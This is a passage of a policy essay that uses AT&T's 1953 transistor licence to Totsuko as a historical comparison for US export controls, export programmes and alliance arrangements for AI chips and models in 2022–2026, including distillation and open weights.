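In *Chip War*, Miller gives much of the credit to Micron, an Idaho company that entered the memory business in the late 1970s and survived. Flamm finds this implausible because most of the growth in American chip sales during the 1990s came from microprocessors and other non-memory chips. This is a strong objection to the book, but Miller's explanation in interviews is closer to Flamm's. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller says that Japanese firms put market share ahead of profit and stayed in memory, where price matters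 most. Intel had meanwhile moved to microprocessors, and software written for its chips protected it from cheaper rivals.

Frey credits the recovery to open competition and to American companies' freedom to rearrange their global supply chains as technology changed, and gives little credit to tariffs or national champions. Flamm gives the government a larger role. In 1987 American chipmakers set up SEMATECH, a research consortium partly funded by the government. According to Flamm, it later took part in an industry-wide effort that cut the time between generations of chipmaking equipment from three years to two, and chip prices then fell faster than ever before. Miller thinks SEMATECH's record was "mixed at best" because it failed to rescue the American makers of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

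The dates support Miller and Frey's account of the recovery itself. Flamm places the faster innovation after 1994, when American companies had already retaken the lead, so SEMATECH's later work may have widened that lead but cannot have created it. The move into microprocessors began earlier and fits the sales figures better. American companies recovered mainly by selling chips that Japanese companies had not learned to make equally well, and Japan remained an ally throughout.

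## What the case can say about sharing AI and chips with allies, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, has tightened the rules several times since. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest change, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI.

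The United States could not keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China alone, because Japanese and Dutch companies also made it. In July 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, without naming China, and the Netherlands followed in September. Seventy years after Morita signed with Western Electric, Washington needed Japan's help to keep chip technology from a rival. This was partly a result of earlier American openness, since Japan's important toolmakers had grown out of the chip industry it built. American controls can now depend on whether allies with their own industries agree to cooperate.

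### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries, even Poland, a NATO member, faced caps on how many chips they could import. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of certain AI models. According to the bureau, this applied only to some advanced closed-weight models, so developers could still publish open weights.

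Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In a statement quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, the bureau said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the earlier rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule is narrower and mostly concerns China. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will rent a significant amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip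 when it came out in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already rent out more than that have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The repeal removed the export category for model weights, so the United States now controls the chips much more closely than the models trained on them.

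Washington has meanwhile made some direct sales to China easier. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip licences with case-by-case review. One condition is that a company may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to American customers. CoCom drew a fairly clear line between allies and communist states, but under the present rules officials could approve a shipment to China and refuse one to Singapore.

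### Programmes for selling and coordinating

An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to promote exports of American AI. The programme is now officially called the American SI Exports Program, because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for the programme, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world".

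Groups of companies had to offer a package with everything from chips and data to models, security and applications. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose 33 on 16 November 2026. American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers, and the companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A later phase, which opened on 30 November, lets a company apply for support for a single deal without offering the whole package.

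*It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This is a sensible rule for spending public money, but Totsuko's licence was a deal that companies pursued on their own, and it served American policy toward Japan quite well without official support. The important difference is that Totsuko bought the right to make transistors, whereas a buyer of an American AI package mainly gets products and services that it will have to keep buying.

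The agreement with Qatar shows how the government attaches conditions to such sales. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), officials will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

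Washington is also trying to coordinate supply chains through Pax Silica, an initiative that covers minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed its declaration in December 2025, and the number had reached 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined in June.

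In November 2026 ten of the partners signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is much weaker than CoCom was. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*). Within days of the signing, the United States put Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

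### Control, diffusion and leverage

For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, analysts and company representatives and sorted their views into three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of close allies, probably including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Supporters of diffusion would spread American technology as widely and quickly as possible. Supporters of leverage would sell it in exchange for concessions, such as better security or a break with Chinese suppliers.

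The case for control is that AI could soon transform military and economic power. If so, even a short lead would be valuable, and a mistake could do great harm. A government with a data centre on its territory could steal model weights from it or seize the building. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 memo Winter-Levy discusses, asked whether the United States wanted a "capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" to control such infrastructure. If more countries reached the frontier, more competitors would also have a reason to cut corners on safety.

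Supporters of diffusion reply that countries denied American technology will find other suppliers or develop their own. Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying American chips, invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign satellite industries grow. Once a country has built its services on one company's cloud and software, switching is expensive, so the first seller has an advantage. On this view, AI is like electricity, and the countries that use it most widely across their economies will gain most, whoever invented it. The transistor licences are decent evidence for this, because Nagler and colleagues found that most of the follow-on inventions came from companies with no connection to Bell.

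The two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will become decisive and whether China can supply what America refuses to sell. AI has advanced quickly since 2024, which strengthens the case for control. Winter-Levy thought China was making too few advanced chips to export many, but that this could change. If AI keeps advancing quickly and China's chip supply stays limited, the case for wide sharing is strongest for allies that are unlikely to misuse the technology and have the skills to add to it, while the case for control is strongest for model weights and large clusters of chips in countries that might let a rival use them.

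Leverage is attractive because it could provide some of both. The Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment while seeking a partnership with Microsoft. But a negotiator who misjudges how much a country needs American chips can lose the sale by asking for too much, or give away a lot by asking for too little. Long negotiations also annoy the buyer. One industry source told Winter-Levy that national chip quotas would amount to a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much Washington trusted each country.

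The Qatar deal is closest to leverage, the export packages are closest to diffusion, and the remote-access rule is closest to control. AT&T's licensing was also closest to diffusion, since the US government does not seem to have asked for anything in return for Totsuko's licence.

### AT&T's patents in the AI debate

Winter-Levy's historical comparisons do not include the transistor. Supporters of diffusion cite Britain's attempt to stop exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly drove customers away from British manufacturers. Winter-Levy illustrates the danger of seizure with the Iranian and Saudi nationalisation of oil and Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal in 1956.

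In *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation* (2026), Mark Jamison brings AT&T's patents into the debate, but to draw a lesson about regulation. Jamison notes that the researchers who named artificial intelligence met at Dartmouth College in 1956, the year the government settled its antitrust suits against AT&T and IBM. Officials were trying to fix the telephone and punch-card industries and did not foresee that computing and communications would merge. Jamison concludes that the episode shows "the limits of our foresight", and does not mention Sony or allies.

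Jamison is right about foresight, and adds that nobody can know whether the decrees slowed AI down. But the essay counts compulsory patent licensing among the restrictions on AT&T, whereas Nagler and colleagues found that licensing encouraged invention by outsiders. If officials cannot predict who will find the best use for an invention, that is a reason to let many people try, though a weaker one when some of them could do serious harm with it.

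### The 1953 licence and what allies can get today

"Sharing AI" can mean several quite different things, and Totsuko's licence resembles some of them much more than others.

| What the ally gets | What it can then make alone | Can the supplier take it back? | Who decides | How easily it reaches a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor patent licence, 1953 | Transistors, once it has worked out how | Perhaps the permission, but not the skill | AT&T, within military limits, and MITI | Slowly, through staff, products and manuals |
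| Finished AI chips | AI models and services, but no chips | Future deliveries and support, but rarely chips already delivered | The seller and the Commerce Department | Fairly easily, through smuggling or remote rental |
| Help building a chip factory | Chips, with imported tools and materials | Tools, parts and servicing, but not skill | The company that owns the process and the governments that control the tools | Slowly, because a rival also needs tools and experienced staff |
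| Open weights | Copies and adapted versions of the model | No | The developer | Immediately, by download |
| Access to a model over the internet | Products that depend on the model, and other models trained on its outputs | Yes, almost at once | The developer | Through false accounts, resellers and distillation |

Helping an ally with a chip factory is the closest match to the transistor licence. In December 2022 IBM agreed to develop its 2-nanometre chip technology with Rapidus, a new Japanese company, and Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York. Iwama had made a similar trip to learn manufacturing in 1954, but he had to memorise the machines he saw, while the Rapidus engineers came as invited partners. MITI twice turned Totsuko down, whereas its successor ministry has put large sums into Rapidus. Totsuko could build its own furnaces with local manufacturers, but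 only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. A modern ally therefore depends on foreign suppliers for much longer, and the United States keeps more influence over it than AT&T had over Totsuko.

Finished chips are much less like the transistor licence. A country that buys them can train models, but learns little about making chips. The 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar give it even less independence, since American companies will decide who uses them. If the Commerce Department later refuses an export licence, Qatar cannot make replacements. But a rival can benefit from a diverted chip without learning to make chips, whereas someone who smuggled a Totsuko transistor out of Japan would have gained very little.

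Totsuko's license gave it permission to make transistors but not most of the know-how. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, gets a finished product that they can copy and modify at once, though they may learn little about how the developer made it. The finished product is enough for many purposes, including dangerous ones. Developers also can't share open weights only with allies. AT&T could restrict its 1952 symposium to approved companies, but anyone with a suitable computer can download a published model.

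When a developer offers access to a model over the internet, it keeps the weights and can close an account. This seems to be the safest way to share, though a customer can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The second model learns to produce similar answers, including the reasoning steps if the stronger model shows them. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated how well this can work in January 2025 with its own R1 model. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while one that DeepSeek trained from the same starting point by trial and error scored 47%.

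Distillation can pass on capability without a licence, a shipment of chips or copied weights. Iwama also reproduced an American process from what he observed, but Western Electric had invited him in and could have stopped the visits. But an AI developer may not know who is behind an account. It can forbid distillation, limit heavy use and hide the reasoning steps, but it still has to give paying customers useful answers. A company that relies on distillation also needs a reasonably good model to start from and its own computing power, so controls on chips still slow it down.

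### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1953 few people knew what transistors would be good for, and even Western Electric's staff advised against using them in radios. The armed forces saw military uses, but a pocket radio company in Tokyo did not look like a threat, and it did not become one for decades. AI is different because governments already fear specific harms. The November 2026 rule mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks and disinformation. Some of AI's most important uses will probably surprise everyone, as the transistor's did, so a government that shares it takes known risks for benefits it can only partly foresee.

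This also changes who makes the decision. Totsuko's licence drew little apparent attention from Washington. In 2026 the National Security Council and the Treasury directed and wrote the rule on remote access to chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A comparable transfer of frontier AI technology today would get close attention.

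AT&T was an unusual seller, a telephone monopoly that faced an antitrust suit and had little to fear from its licensees. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sell the technology itself, and would create competitors if they taught foreign companies to make it. They have good reasons to sell chips and subscriptions abroad but much less reason to sell know-how. The companies in a position most like AT&T's are those that make their money mainly from something else. Meta, whose main business is advertising, strongly opposed controls on model weights, and Mark Zuckerberg argued that a closed approach would make American leadership in AI less likely. A chipmaker also gains when good models are free, since people need chips to run them. But a company can abandon openness when its business changes. AT&T's settlement obliged it to license its existing patents whether or not that still suited it, and no AI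 developer has a similar obligation.

Japan's position in 1953 was unusual too. The American occupation had ended only the year before, American troops remained under a security treaty, and Japan needed the American market. It could compete with American companies but could hardly join the Soviet bloc. Of the nine countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the UK have mutual defence treaties with it. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE do not, and several of them have close commercial ties to China. These five have more choice about whom to work with than Japan had, though that does not make them hostile. Even Japan's dependence did not prevent Toshiba Machine from selling restricted equipment to the Soviet Union. Today a data centre operator can give a rival access to advanced chips without shipping anything.
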